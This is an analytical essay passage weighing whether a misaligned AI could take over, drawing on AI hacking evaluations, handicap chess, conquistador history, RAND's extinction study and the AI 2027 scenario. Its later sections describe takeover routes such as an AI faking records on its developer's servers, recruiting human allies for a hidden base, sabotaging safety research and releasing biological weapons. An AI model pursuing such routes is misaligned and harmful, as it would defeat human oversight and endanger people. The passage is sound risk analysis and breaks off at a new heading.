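Hacking is easier to measure than persuasion because an attack on a computer either works or fails. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, builds simulated networks and has AI models try to take them over. One of these, The Last Ones, represents a company network. An attacker has to complete 32 steps, which the institute estimates would take a human expert 20 hours.

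AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 this Anthropic model became the first to complete the whole attack, in three of ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps across all ten. A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version succeeded in six of ten. With so few attempts, the difference could be due to chance, but the newer version also completed a second network, Cooling Tower, which no model had done before.

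Models also get further when they can work for longer. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models from August 2024 to February 2026 and found that each tenfold increase in the computing they used improved performance by a similar amount, with no sign of a plateau.

These networks had no defenders, and a model was not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI then spent five months building a harder network, Zero Energy, with help from the security company SpecterOps. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cyber security agency, helped review its design. Zero Energy has automated protection on its computers, and its builders did not deliberately leave a way in. On 1 December 2026, AISI announced that two OpenAI models had taken control of the part they were told to attack. Mathur gives the number of successful runs in *OpenAI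 GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*.

| Network | Model | Runs completed | Defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, April | 3 of 10 | None active |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | None active |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 | None active |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None | Automated protection |
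| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | Automated protection |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | Automated protection |

Twelve successes in twelve runs are strong evidence of reliability, though a model with a 78% success rate would still succeed in all twelve about 5% of the time. A typical successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

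The test also favoured the attacker in several ways. Nobody was watching the network or responding to the attack, AISI had turned off the models' safeguards, and one standard Windows protection was not running. A misconfigured router also gave the models more access at the start than AISI intended. The NCSC's Peter Haigh, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, said the results do not show that a model could evade a capable security team. However, AISI regards the result as "a floor, not a ceiling", as quoted in The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), and better tools or larger budgets might improve it.

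The router mistake is also realistic. Specialists had designed the network to be secure and reviewed it, yet they missed an error. Ordinary networks are older and much more complicated, so their defenders can expect to make more such mistakes.

### Expert teams and real institutions

Zero Energy shows that AI can defeat defences experts have prepared in advance, but not that it can beat the experts themselves while they are responding.

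Most direct contests between AI and human hackers have used earlier models. The Decoder's *AI agents outperform human teams in hacking competitions* describes two that Palisade Research organized in 2025. In the first, against about 150 human teams, four AI agents solved 19 of 20 puzzles and the best finished in the top 5%, though the best human teams kept pace. In the second, which had nearly 18,000 human players and harder tasks, the best AI solved 20 of 62 and finished 859th, ahead of about 90% of the teams. A current model would probably do much better, given the progress since then, but both contests tested attacking skill without any defenders.

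Commercial products are also harder to break into than most test networks. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes tests on current software and hardware with no planted weaknesses. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 63% of the easy tasks, compared with 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and in 30% of the medium ones, compared with 15%.

Attacks on governments in the autumn of 2026 show what happens when institutions can respond. WXXI News' *Canadian government detects suspected AI-assisted cyberattack* (2026) describes three of them:

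- The European Commission detected an AI-assisted attack on 22 October. It temporarily shut down several applications and had restored most of them by 19 November.
- Canada's foreign ministry discovered a breach in its system for export permits on 25 November, shut the system down and restored it within days.
- An attack on Britain's welfare and pensions department forced some online services offline in late November.

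Britain kept paying benefits and pensions despite a cyber attack on the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP). IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* reports that the department had found no evidence of lost customer data but was still investigating. The National Cyber Security Centre said recent AI-assisted attacks used old weaknesses, but that their speed, persistence and low cost were new.

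These institutions suffered real disruption but kept working, which is some evidence against a skilled AI hacker being able to paralyse a state quickly. But the attackers may not have been trying to do that, and they probably had weaker models than the ones that solved Zero Energy. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July also lost access within days, but they were only trying to pass a test.

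### When attackers and defenders have the same AI

Barak and Edelman suggest that people with AI tools could "formally verify" far more software, which means proving mathematically that it does what its designers specified. This work would also protect against today's human criminals. But people would still have to specify correctly what the software should do, which was Kosoy's objection.

Most defenders will rely on finding and repairing weaknesses before someone exploits them. Suppose a program has *N* weaknesses. The defender finds and repairs each one with probability *d*, and an attacker independently finds each one with probability *a*. The expected number of weaknesses that the attacker can use is

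*N* × (1 − *d*) × *a*.

| Defender's chance, *d* | Attacker's chance, *a* | Usable weaknesses out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 9 |
| 50% | 50% | 25 |
| 90% | 90% | 9 |
| 99% | 99% | About 1 |
| 50% | 90% | 45 |

If both sides always have equally good AI, progress helps the attacker at first because it exposes weaknesses nobody could find before. Later it helps the defender, who by then has repaired nearly everything. But even one remaining weakness may be enough for an attacker. The last row shows how much the defender loses by falling behind.

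Defenders are already using AI in this way. AISI tried several models on its own platform, and all of them found weaknesses worth fixing. In trials described in *When AI leaves the lab*, British government teams got their best results by giving models narrow tasks within a structured process, with a human expert checking anything important. This resembles Drexler's idea of AI services and suggests that useful defence does not require a single agent with broad authority.

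AI can also respond during an attack, though early results are mixed at best. In each of ten simulated attacks on a company network, AI attackers compromised at least two machines despite active AI defenders.

Developers have tried to give defenders a head start. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) notes that Anthropic announced Mythos Preview alongside a programme of more than $100 million to secure critical software. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI offered approved defenders a version of GPT-5.6 Sol with fewer restrictions on security work. Many defenders had complained that ordinary versions refused their requests.

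The head start may be short. In 2025, AISI found that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were 6 to 10 months behind the best models at hacking. By December 2026, the NCSC put the gap at 4 to 6 months and expected open models to match Astra during 2027, according to Help Net Security. Large organizations can take months to replace old systems, and some cannot be patched.

A head start for defenders also helps only against attackers who have to wait for a model's release. A misaligned AI could be an unreleased model, like most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face. It could then attack from inside the company that built it before any outside defender had used it. To match it, defenders might need copies of the same AI, and they would have to decide whether to trust those copies.

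## Whether intelligence overcomes a disadvantage in resources

A misaligned AI would probably start with little money, few allies and no legal standing, even if it were very good at persuasion or hacking. Grace points out that the argument for catastrophe assumes the smarter party will eventually gain control despite these disadvantages. She agrees that intelligence helps in acquiring power, but so do money, social standing, allies, visible trustworthiness and not facing discrimination. She knows of no reason to think an advantage in intelligence will outweigh disadvantages in all the others.

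She separates two claims that people often confuse. One is that whoever has more control now will have an even larger share later. The other is that whoever is more intelligent will have the larger share later, even if they start with less. The two can conflict, because the first predicts that a party with more control but less intelligence will pull further ahead.

Suppose David has 100 times Charlotte's resources and his grow by 5% a year. If hers grow by 10% a year because she is smarter, she catches up in about 99 years. If hers double every year, she catches up in about seven. But if hers grow by 10% and David's wealth buys him better opportunities, so that his also grow by 10%, she never catches up. Whether intelligence overcomes a disadvantage in resources therefore depends on how much it speeds up growth, and on whether David lets Charlotte go on growing once he notices.

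### Elephants, earnings and elections

Grace first draws evidence from other species. Elephants are much more intelligent than gnats, yet they do not rule gnats or have obviously more control over the environment. This shows that intelligence does not automatically bring control, but elephants have never tried to control gnats. Humans do try to control other species. They have driven elephants out of most of their former range but have failed to get rid of mosquitoes.

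Most of Grace's evidence concerns people. Someone with an IQ of 130, higher than about 98% of the population, apparently earns very roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than someone of average IQ. Those figures match a 2007 study by the economist Jay Zagorsky, who also found almost no relationship between IQ and wealth after allowing for other factors. Wealth is probably closer than income to what Grace means by control. She adds that Mensa, the society for people with high IQs, is not a major force in the world.

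Grace also notes that many people who get rich and famous through mental ability do so by displaying it, like writers, actors and comedians. Scientists and engineers, who use theirs to make decisions about the world, less often become extremely rich. If intelligence were so useful for strategy, she would expect using it to pay at least as well as displaying it. She allows that the difference may exist only because certain fields happen to give nearly all the rewards to a few stars.

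Elected politicians are smarter than average, but Grace describes the difference as a slightly shifted curve. A small shift in the average can multiply the share of people with very high IQs. If politicians average 0.7 standard deviations above the population and vary as much as everyone else, nearly 10% of them have an IQ of at least 130, about four times the usual share. In that case, intelligence clearly helps people win office, although about 90% of winners have an IQ below 130.

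### Test scores of Swedish leaders

Barak and Edelman use better data, from Ernesto Dal Bó and colleagues' study of Swedish men who took an intelligence test when the army examined them for service. The table gives the average score, in standard deviations above the mean, and the average yearly earnings for several occupations.

| Occupation | Score | Earnings (thousand kronor) |
|---|---|---|
| Mayors | +0.6 | 679 |
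| Members of parliament | +0.7 | 802 |
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | +0.4 | 675 |
| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | +0.6 | 1,046 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | +0.85 | 1,926 |
| Doctors | +1.2 | 640 |
| Lawyers and judges | +0.9 | 568 |
| Economists | +1.0 | 530 |
| Political scientists | +0.9 | 513 |

Mayors, members of parliament and chief executives make decisions that affect more people, and for longer, than people in the other occupations do. They earn more but score lower on the tests. Barak and Edelman think AI's main advantage over people will be processing a lot of information quickly, a skill the tests roughly measure in humans. If that skill mattered most in leading companies or countries, they argue, leaders would come from the top 0.1% of scores, about three standard deviations above the mean. They find it implausible that firms are hiring the wrong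 people, given how much firms pay their chief executives.

They also doubt that talent for leadership is as measurable or transferable as talent for chess or mathematics. Steve Jobs, for example, was far more successful at Apple than at NeXT, the computer company he founded between his two periods at Apple.

The top 0.1% is too demanding a benchmark. Suppose chief executives are the top 0.1% of men on some overall measure of suitability, and intelligence accounts for a quarter of the differences in it. Their average intelligence would be only about 1.7 standard deviations above the mean, even though intelligence mattered a great deal. The actual figure for large firms is 0.85, which implies that intelligence accounts for about 6% of the differences. Barak and Edelman are therefore right that other things matter much more in choosing a chief executive, at least among the people who now compete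 for the job.

The army's scale also runs only from 1 to 9, and the top 4% of men all get a 9. A man in the top 0.1% therefore gets the same mark as one who just makes the top 4%, so the data provide little evidence about whether exceptional intelligence brings exceptional results.

The table also contains some evidence for the other side, because chief executives' scores rise with the size of the firm. Renée Adams, Matti Keloharju and Samuli Knüpfer, who studied the same army tests in *Are CEOs Born Leaders?* (2018), found that the heads of large companies were about as intelligent as doctors. This weakens the contrast between short-term professions and long-term leadership. But they also found that managers with a better combination of traits outnumbered the heads of large companies by more than a hundred to one, so ability alone rarely decided who got to the top.

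### Whether people differ enough to show anything

All of this evidence compares humans with other humans, so defenders of the original argument can reply that people are so similar in ability that other advantages easily outweigh the differences, while a gap as large as the one between humans and chimpanzees would be decisive. A reader of Grace's essay made the related point that studies usually stop at an IQ of about 130, and the most powerful people may score higher.

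Grace anticipates this reply and answers that human abilities often vary a lot. In chess, the best and worst players are about 2,000 rating points apart. She cites guesses that an amateur is 400 to 2,800 points better than someone who moves at random, so the range of human skill may be as wide as the gap between random play and an amateur. Computers also took decades to cross the human range, reaching amateur level in the 1950s, soon after research began, and world-champion level only in 1997.

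The spread of chess ratings mostly reflects practice and specialized talent. In 2016, Alexander Burgoyne and colleagues combined earlier studies and found a correlation of only about 0.24 between reasoning ability and chess skill, which means that differences in reasoning ability account for about 6% of the differences in chess skill. A wide range of chess skill is therefore weak evidence of a wide range of general intelligence.

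The same finding is a reason not to rely on the Swedish data. Reasoning ability explains about 6% of the differences between human chess players, yet chess programs became unbeatable, partly because they examine millions of positions a second, far outside the range in which humans differ. The 6% figure would therefore have been a poor guide to how much a machine could gain from far more mental power. Intelligence could likewise explain little about who becomes a chief executive and still matter greatly for an AI outside the human range. The comparison does not show that it would, because chess programs also benefited from being designed specifically for chess.

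### Chess with missing pieces

Handicap chess, in which the stronger player starts without some pieces, is a cleaner test of skill against resources because both sides know the exact handicap and the human players have known ratings.

Leela Chess Zero is an open-source program based on the ideas behind AlphaZero. Its ordinary version is poorly suited to handicap games because it assumes perfect replies, so it rates every move as losing once it is a queen down. Volunteers therefore trained special versions against programs that imitate human play, including its mistakes. These versions search for positions in which a person is likely to make a mistake.

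On the usual scale, a pawn is worth 1 point, a knight or bishop 3, a rook 5 and a queen 9, so each side normally starts with 39 points. In the table, "strength" is Leela's starting total as a share of its opponent's. Times such as "3 min + 1 s" mean three minutes for the whole game plus a second for each move.

| Leela's handicap | Strength | Human's time | Opponent | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
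| Knight | 92% | Blitz (a few minutes) | Hikaru Nakamura, world no. 2 | Leela won 14–2 |
| Knight | 92% | 15 min + 10 s | Grandmaster Alex Lenderman | Leela reportedly won 19, drew 3, lost 2 |
| Knight | 92% | 60 min + 30 s | Grandmaster Joel Benjamin | Benjamin won the match |
| Queen for a knight | 83% | Up to 3 min | International masters and a grandmaster | Leela scored over 86% |
| Queen for a knight | 83% | 3 min + 1 s | Grandmaster Jeffery Xiong | Xiong won 20–14 |

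Nakamura lost in blitz (McShane 2025, *Man and machine*). Benjamin had much more time. In his eight-game match, he had an hour per game, while Leela moved almost instantly (Leela Chess Zero 2025, *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin*). Grandmaster Larry Kaufman, who helps to run the handicap bots, thought the match was close enough to make beating grandmasters on these terms a realistic goal for Leela (Kaufman 2025, *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match*).

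In the queen-for-knight games, Leela plays without its queen and the human plays without a knight. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) describes a $300 prize for the first strong titled player to win more games than they lost over 30 consecutive blitz games. Several grandmasters failed to win it. After about 300 games, Kaufman added a second per move, and Xiong, one of the best blitz players in the world, eventually won the prize despite a losing record on his first day. At that speed, Leela performed at grandmaster strength, like a human with an international blitz rating of about 2580. At faster speeds, it performed over 100 points better.

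Leela is hard to beat in fast games even when it plays without a queen. Kaufman (2025), in *I toast to LeelaqueenOdds and its creators*, cites a survey of games with three minutes plus two seconds a move. To break even, a human needed a blitz rating of 2767 on the chess site Lichess when Leela moved first, but only 2607 when the human did. The 2767 figure corresponds to an international rating of roughly 2350, the level of a strong master. With one minute plus a second a move, a human needed about 2550, and with one minute alone nobody except Nakamura had scored 40%.

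Giving up a rook is a larger handicap than giving up a knight and a smaller one than giving up a queen. *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (Leela Chess Zero, 2025) reports that 19 strong players faced Leela in November 2025, with 90 minutes each and mostly with an extra rook. For decades everyone would have expected a master to win such a game, but the organizers concluded that this was no longer guaranteed.

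Superior skill can therefore make up for a surprisingly large disadvantage, and the disadvantage it can overcome has grown. A decade earlier, the best program was about level with typical grandmasters in blitz when it gave up a knight. But the program's success depends heavily on the human having little time. Given long enough, a strong player can exchange pieces until few are left and then check every threat. One commenter on *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* had played perhaps 15 ordinary games in his life. He eventually won this way after nine games in which Leela started without its bishops and knights.

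The ordinary public results may also overstate Leela's strength. According to *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, people who start winning tend to stop or choose a smaller handicap, while those who keep losing play on. Leela's speed also tempts players to move too fast.

### What chess leaves out

Leela never starts with much less material than its opponent. It has 77% of the opponent's material without its queen, and 69% without both bishops and both knights. An AI that had just escaped from a laboratory might have far less than 1% of humanity's resources. In chess, 1% of the starting material is less than half a pawn, and no player could win with that, however skilled.

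The humans in these games also play alone. A person with an extra queen who could consult an ordinary chess program would win almost every game, so the results are weak evidence about how humans with their own AI tools would do. The players can also try again after losing, which is how Xiong improved, but a society that lost control might not get a second attempt.

Other differences between chess and a real conflict favour the AI. Unlike a chess player, the weaker side in a real conflict could reduce its initial disadvantage by winning allies, including from the other side, developing new technology, and concealing its forces. Alliances and secrecy would also let it avoid fighting until the odds had improved. Defenders can use the same methods, and they have more to offer potential allies.

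### The conquest of Mexico

Kokotajlo (2020), in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, used three historical cases involving alliances and deception to argue against the view that an AI could take over only if it had more power than the rest of the world combined. On that view, an AI that starts in a single laboratory would need almost godlike technology to take over.

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. He made allies on the way to the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, a city of over 200,000 people, and took the emperor hostage in his own palace. When the Spanish governor sent a force twice as large to arrest him, Cortés defeated it and recruited the survivors. In 1520 the city's inhabitants drove him out, inflicting heavy losses, but he returned the following year.

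| Final assault, May 1521 | Cortés's side | Aztec side |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish soldiers | about 1,000 | none |
| Local warriors | 80,000–200,000 | 80,000–300,000 |
| Boats | 13 | 400 |
| Cannons | 16 | none |

Spaniards made up about 1% of Cortés's army in the final battle against the Aztecs. Most of his warriors came from peoples such as the Tlaxcalans, who had their own reasons to fight the Aztecs. With these allies, his army may have been about as large as the Aztec army, so the battle was not a victory of 1,000 men over hundreds of thousands.

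In the talk *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo described conquest as largely diplomatic. A conqueror doesn't have to defeat everybody at once, because each victory brings allies for the next one and people obey whoever they expect others to obey. An AI might similarly gain power by advising one human faction against another, until it became the real ruler.

Pizarro followed a similar pattern with his 168 men in the Inca Empire from 1532. He captured the emperor Atahualpa at a supposedly peaceful meeting, gave orders through him for months, and later ruled through puppet emperors. Kokotajlo's third case is Afonso de Albuquerque, who by 1513 had seized a chain of ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal. He usually had about a thousand European soldiers, and in several battles his enemies had more cannons than he did.

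Kokotajlo thinks the Spanish and Portuguese conquerors had better technology than their opponents, but not overwhelmingly better. He doubts that 500 local warriors with Cortés's equipment and training would have conquered Mexico. He thinks the Europeans succeeded partly because they were also better at strategy and diplomacy, since they had experience of conquering distant peoples and their opponents had no experience of dealing with conquerors.

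The conquerors could have won without being more intelligent than the people they conquered. The cases show that a small group can overcome a huge disadvantage in numbers, but these groups did so through experience, together with tools developed over centuries across Europe, Asia and Africa. Kokotajlo supposes that superior intelligence might do for an AI what experience did for Cortés. It may, but the AI would have no experience of conquest, and its opponents would know about past conquests such as Cortés's.

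### How much disease contributed

Critics, including Matthew Barnett, a writer on AI, replied that disease was a major reason the Spanish conquests succeeded. Smallpox from Europe reached the Inca Empire before Pizarro did. It probably killed the emperor Huayna Capac and his chosen heir, which led to a civil war over the succession that Atahualpa had just won when Pizarro arrived. In Mexico, an epidemic in 1520 killed the new Aztec emperor and disrupted the army's command, and the sick could neither fight nor grow food. Critics also pointed out that Europeans conquered most of Africa only in the late 19th century, when local diseases no longer protected its inhabitants so well.

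If they are right, the lesson for AI is that a small advantage in technology and strategy would not usually be enough to conquer a functioning society, though it might be enough against one that was already collapsing.

Kokotajlo answered that even if disease had reduced the strength of the two empires by 90%, they would still have been hundreds or thousands of times as large as the invading forces. The critics doubted that power falls in proportion to population, since a state that loses most of its people and leaders may stop working altogether. Kokotajlo also pointed out that disease did not help Albuquerque. In Mexico, it killed Cortés's allies as well as his enemies, and arrived only after he had taken the emperor hostage.

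Kokotajlo at first added a caveat that such conquests are possible "In times of chaos & disruption, at least." After reading three long history books, he withdrew it and stood by his original claims. The timing in Mexico partly supports him, because Cortés gained his first hold on the empire without help from smallpox. But Cortés then lost the capital and recaptured it only after the epidemic, so nobody can say whether he would have won without the epidemic.

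### What historians add

Historians tend to combine these explanations. In *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003), Matthew Restall emphasizes disease, divisions among the native peoples and steel weapons. He also describes seizing a local ruler as standard Spanish practice, which fits Kokotajlo's point about experience. The military historian John Guilmartin gave more weight to equipment in an essay on the Inca war, arguing that steel, horses and disciplined group fighting made the Spaniards far superior in open battle. If he is right, Kokotajlo understates the technological gap, and his cases are weaker evidence that a modest lead would be enough.

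Portuguese success was also more limited than it looks. In *Empires of the Weak* (2019), the political scientist J. C. Sharman argues that Europeans in Asia mostly held ports and sea routes, which the great land empires cared little about, and deferred to those empires on land. Albuquerque failed to take Aden in 1513, and Ming China defeated Portuguese ships in 1521 and 1522.

Other expeditions failed completely. Pánfilo de Narváez, whom Cortés had defeated in Mexico, landed in Florida in 1528 with about 300 men, of whom four survived. Kokotajlo guessed that six to twelve Spanish expeditions in the Americas found little and starved, but he did not count them as failed conquests because there was no other great empire to conquer.

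The Maya, who had no single emperor to capture, held out much longer than the Aztecs or Incas, and the Spaniards took their last independent kingdom only in 1697. Humanity, too, has no single ruler whose capture would bring everyone else under control. But it also resembles the peoples of central Mexico, many of whom sided with dangerous strangers against a neighbour they already hated. One of these peoples, the Tlaxcalans, kept special privileges under Spanish rule for generations, though the Spaniards broke many of their promises to their allies.

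## What a takeover would physically require

Cortés's allies fought in his army and fed it, and thousands of their porters carried the parts of his 13 boats over the mountains towards Tenochtitlan. A misaligned AI would depend on people for far more. However good its plans were, it would need computers to run on, electricity, cooling, spare parts and eventually new chips, and people still do most of the physical work that provides these.

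### Computers, power and repair

Large computer systems often break down. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta described 54 days of training on 16,384 AI chips. Training stopped unexpectedly 419 times, or about once every three hours, and nearly 60% of the stoppages came from faults in the chips or their memory. Software handled almost all of the stoppages, and staff had to intervene substantially only three times. But while software can work around a broken part, it can't physically replace it.

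At that rate, about one chip in ten develops a fault each year. If every fault were permanent and nobody replaced the chips, half of them would have failed after six and a half years. Many faults disappear after a restart, so the chips might last longer.

Electricity would run out much sooner. A data centre's backup generators usually have fuel for a few days at most, and a power grid needs people to deliver fuel and repair lines after storms. Solar panels and batteries would last for years, but something would still have to maintain them.

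New chips are the hardest part to replace. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. Its newest model arrives in about 250 crates, and some 250 engineers need roughly six months to assemble it. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, employs more than 80,000 people. Its factories already move silicon wafers around automatically, and much of the remaining human work is installing machines, repairing them and finding out why something went wrong.

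An AI would not need to replace all this labour at once. It would need to control a power supply almost immediately, but it could run on existing chips for years while it built an industry to make more.

### A base of its own

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Karnofsky tries to show how AI systems without bodies could acquire physical resources. They would need at least one "AI headquarters", a place where they could run servers and factories without people shutting them down. They might recruit human allies to rent the property and reward them with profitable inventions. Since the property would officially belong to people, the authorities could easily miss the danger. Later, the base might have enough weapons to deter an attack, as many small countries do.

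Power consumption limits the size of a secret base. A server with eight Nvidia H100 chips draws about 10 kilowatts. If each server could run ten copies of the AI, a thousand copies would need one megawatt, which a small data centre uses without attracting attention. A million copies would need a gigawatt, the output of a large nuclear reactor.

Karnofsky also suggests that AI systems could avoid this problem by staying on their developer's servers and faking the records, so that they seemed to be working for the company. Nobody would question the electricity bill, but people could still disconnect the buildings.

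### Killing, ruling and outliving people

How much an AI would need depends on what it was trying to do.

| Outcome | What the AI would need | What people could still do for it |
|---|---|---|
| Killing nearly everyone | A weapon that reaches people all over the world, and enough secrecy to use it | Everything, until the attack |
| Ruling people who remain alive | Ways to watch, reward and threaten them, and protection for its own computers | Run power stations, mines and factories |
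| Surviving after humans are gone | Machines that can supply power, make repairs and eventually produce chips | Nothing |

An AI that killed everyone while it still needed people to keep it running would soon shut down. That would deter an AI only if its goal required it to survive.

An AI that ruled people would need the least machinery, because those people would keep the economy running. Around 1900, roughly a thousand senior officials of the Indian Civil Service, most of them British, administered nearly 300 million people. They relied on a large army and on hundreds of thousands of Indian clerks, police and soldiers who kept doing their jobs. An AI ruler would likewise depend on many people who could stop obeying it.

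### RAND's study of human extinction

RAND, an American research organization known for its work on nuclear strategy, studied the most extreme of these outcomes in *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Michael Vermeer, who led the work, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* He and his team, made up of a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician, tried to disprove their own hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely dispersed.

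They asked whether an AI could succeed, not whether it would try, and they did not count a collapse of civilization as success. They examined three routes: nuclear war, disease and climate change.

Some people would probably survive even if an AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 nuclear warheads. There are too few to hit everyone or to contaminate all farmland.

The team considered a pandemic a plausible but very difficult route. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough for the species to recover. Leaving only 5,000 survivors would require a death rate of about 99.99994%. The team thought that engineered diseases could kill nearly everyone they reached, but the AI would still have to find the communities that had isolated themselves.

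Ordinary global warming would not cause extinction, since people could move towards the poles. Some industrial gases are far more powerful greenhouse gases than carbon dioxide and could make the whole planet uninhabitable, but an AI would have to organize the production of hundreds of millions of tonnes of them without international inspectors stopping it.

Vermeer writes that for any of these routes, an AI would need the goal of causing extinction, control over the key physical systems, and the ability to win human help and hide its actions for long enough. It would also need to keep operating without people, because it would have to go on killing after society had collapsed. The team concluded that an AI lacking any of these four things would fail, but they thought somebody could plausibly create an AI with all four, perhaps unintentionally. Vermeer writes that it is "not absurd" to say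 AI could one day kill everyone.

An AI would probably not need to aim for human extinction to cause it. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued on the Clearer Thinking podcast that if an AI does not care about people and uses the world's resources for its own ends, people tend to die as a side effect. This could happen, for example, if an AI covered the planet with its own factories.

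RAND's finding is also weak evidence about whether AI could take control. A war that left 800,000 people alive would not count as extinction, but the survivors would have little control over the world.

### Technologies nobody has foreseen

Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky would reject RAND's method. In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that a superintelligence would find technologies people have not thought of. On this view, neither a study of three known threats nor a list of the factories it lacks can set a limit on what it could do. *Resources for Chapter 6*, the online supplement to the chapter "We'd Lose", calls any attempt to contain or keep up with such an AI "a dicey affair".

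The argument resembles an amateur's prediction about a chess game against Stockfish. He can't say which moves will beat him, but he can be sure he will lose. Yudkowsky has also used the example of people in the 11th century who receive plans for an air conditioner. They might build it and still be surprised when cold air came out, because they did not know the physical law behind it. Similarly, an AI might find a way to grow what it needed without a chip factory, much as living cells build copies of themselves.

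It is hard to test whether a superintelligence could defeat humanity. Confidence in the chess engine Stockfish comes from thousands of games, but nobody has watched a superintelligence compete with a civilization. Yudkowsky and Soares expect people to be unable to think of a technology that would defeat humanity, so critics' failure to think of one is no evidence against them. 80,000 Hours' *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?* lists several responses to their book, including a critique by Matthew Barnett and two colleagues titled *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. Lawfare's review treats it as an open question whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity. The doubters' view is also hard to test, because no list of obstacles can rule out an unknown method that avoids them.

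The history of nuclear weapons supports both sides to some extent. In 1930 nobody could have listed nuclear fission as a danger, because nobody had discovered it. But after the discovery in December 1938, producing and testing a bomb still took six and a half years and enormous plants.

Experiments would slow down an AI too, at least when each one depends on the result of the last. Suppose a new technology needs 20 rounds of experiments, each taking two weeks. Even an AI that needed no time to think would have to wait 40 weeks, and running more experiments at once would not help. If it could learn enough from five rounds, it would wait only ten weeks. Yudkowsky and Soares's case is therefore stronger if a superintelligence can learn much more from each experiment than people can. Researchers could test this in a limited way by counting how many rounds AI systems and expert teams need to solve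 the same laboratory problem.

A delay protects people only if they notice what the AI is building. They might not, because the AI could do the experiments openly, as part of medical or industrial research that people had asked for.

### The takeover in AI 2027

Kokotajlo and his colleagues tried to describe a takeover step by step in *AI 2027*. They admit that this is like predicting the moves of a much better chess player, but they thought an abstract claim that the AI would find a way to win would be less useful.

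In the scenario, an American company called OpenBrain discovers signs that its AI, Agent-4, is sabotaging safety research. A committee of company and government representatives votes 6–4 to keep using it. Agent-4 then designs a successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's interests instead of OpenBrain's. By the end of 2027 Agent-5 could plausibly attempt a coup, but people might still shut it down, so it continues to be helpful.

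| Date in the scenario | What the AI controls | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| December 2027 | Much of OpenBrain's work, and the advice that senior officials receive | Nearly all physical work |
| End of 2028 | Special economic zones that produce a million robots a month | Build factories under AI direction |
| Late 2029 | More zones around the world, with armies of drones | Supply a few goods to the robot economy |
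| Mid-2030 | An economy that can do without people | Nothing the AI needs |

In *AI 2027*, the United States and China build the zones because each fears the other's weapons. Workers who have lost their jobs to AI move there for high pay and receive detailed instructions through phones and special glasses. In 2029 the American and Chinese AIs negotiate a peace and propose a joint successor, Consensus-1, which secretly serves them both. Consensus-1 kills most people with biological weapons in mid-2030, and drones hunt down the survivors. The short version makes clear that the attack comes only after there are enough robots.

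This AI has all four of the capabilities RAND describes by 2030, but it gets most of them from people who think they are investing in their own prosperity and defence. Part of this is already realistic. The AI shopkeeper Luna hired human staff in 2026, though it managed them badly.

### Robots today and in the scenario

The number of robots is much less realistic so far. Factories around the world installed about 542,000 industrial robots in 2024, according to the International Federation of Robotics. The research firm Omdia counted about 13,000 humanoid robots shipped in 2025. A million robots a month is 12 million a year, about 22 times the industrial total and over 900 times the humanoid total.

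Kokotajlo and his colleagues expect that converting existing factories, as many countries did in the Second World War, would close the gap. The world makes about 90 million motor vehicles a year, most of them much heavier than a robot, so overall manufacturing capacity may be less of an obstacle than the supply of suitable motors, sensors and batteries and the time it takes to refit a factory.

One estimate of how fast a robot economy could grow is based on car factories. A modern car factory produces about its own weight in cars in less than a year. By analogy, the estimate is that a fully robotic economy run by superintelligences might also double in less than a year. But a car factory doesn't build more car factories, and it buys its steel, chips and machine tools from elsewhere. A self-sufficient robot economy would have to reproduce all of those suppliers too.

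Factories making a million robots a month at the end of 2028 might still not produce enough by 2030. If output doubled every year, they would make about 32 million more robots by mid-2030, compared with roughly 3.6 billion human workers today. If it doubled every three months, they would make about 270 million. The AI could manage with fewer workers than humanity has, because it would not need to grow food or care for anyone, but the ending seems to require output to grow much faster than doubling every year.

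An AI might also take over robots that people had built for their own use. RAND researchers warn that millions of robots could be "a software update away" from serving a hostile AI, although they think good security practices could reduce the risk. In another RAND scenario, AI also controls water and power systems. As robots replace more human labour, an attacker gains more by hacking them.

### Buterin's reply

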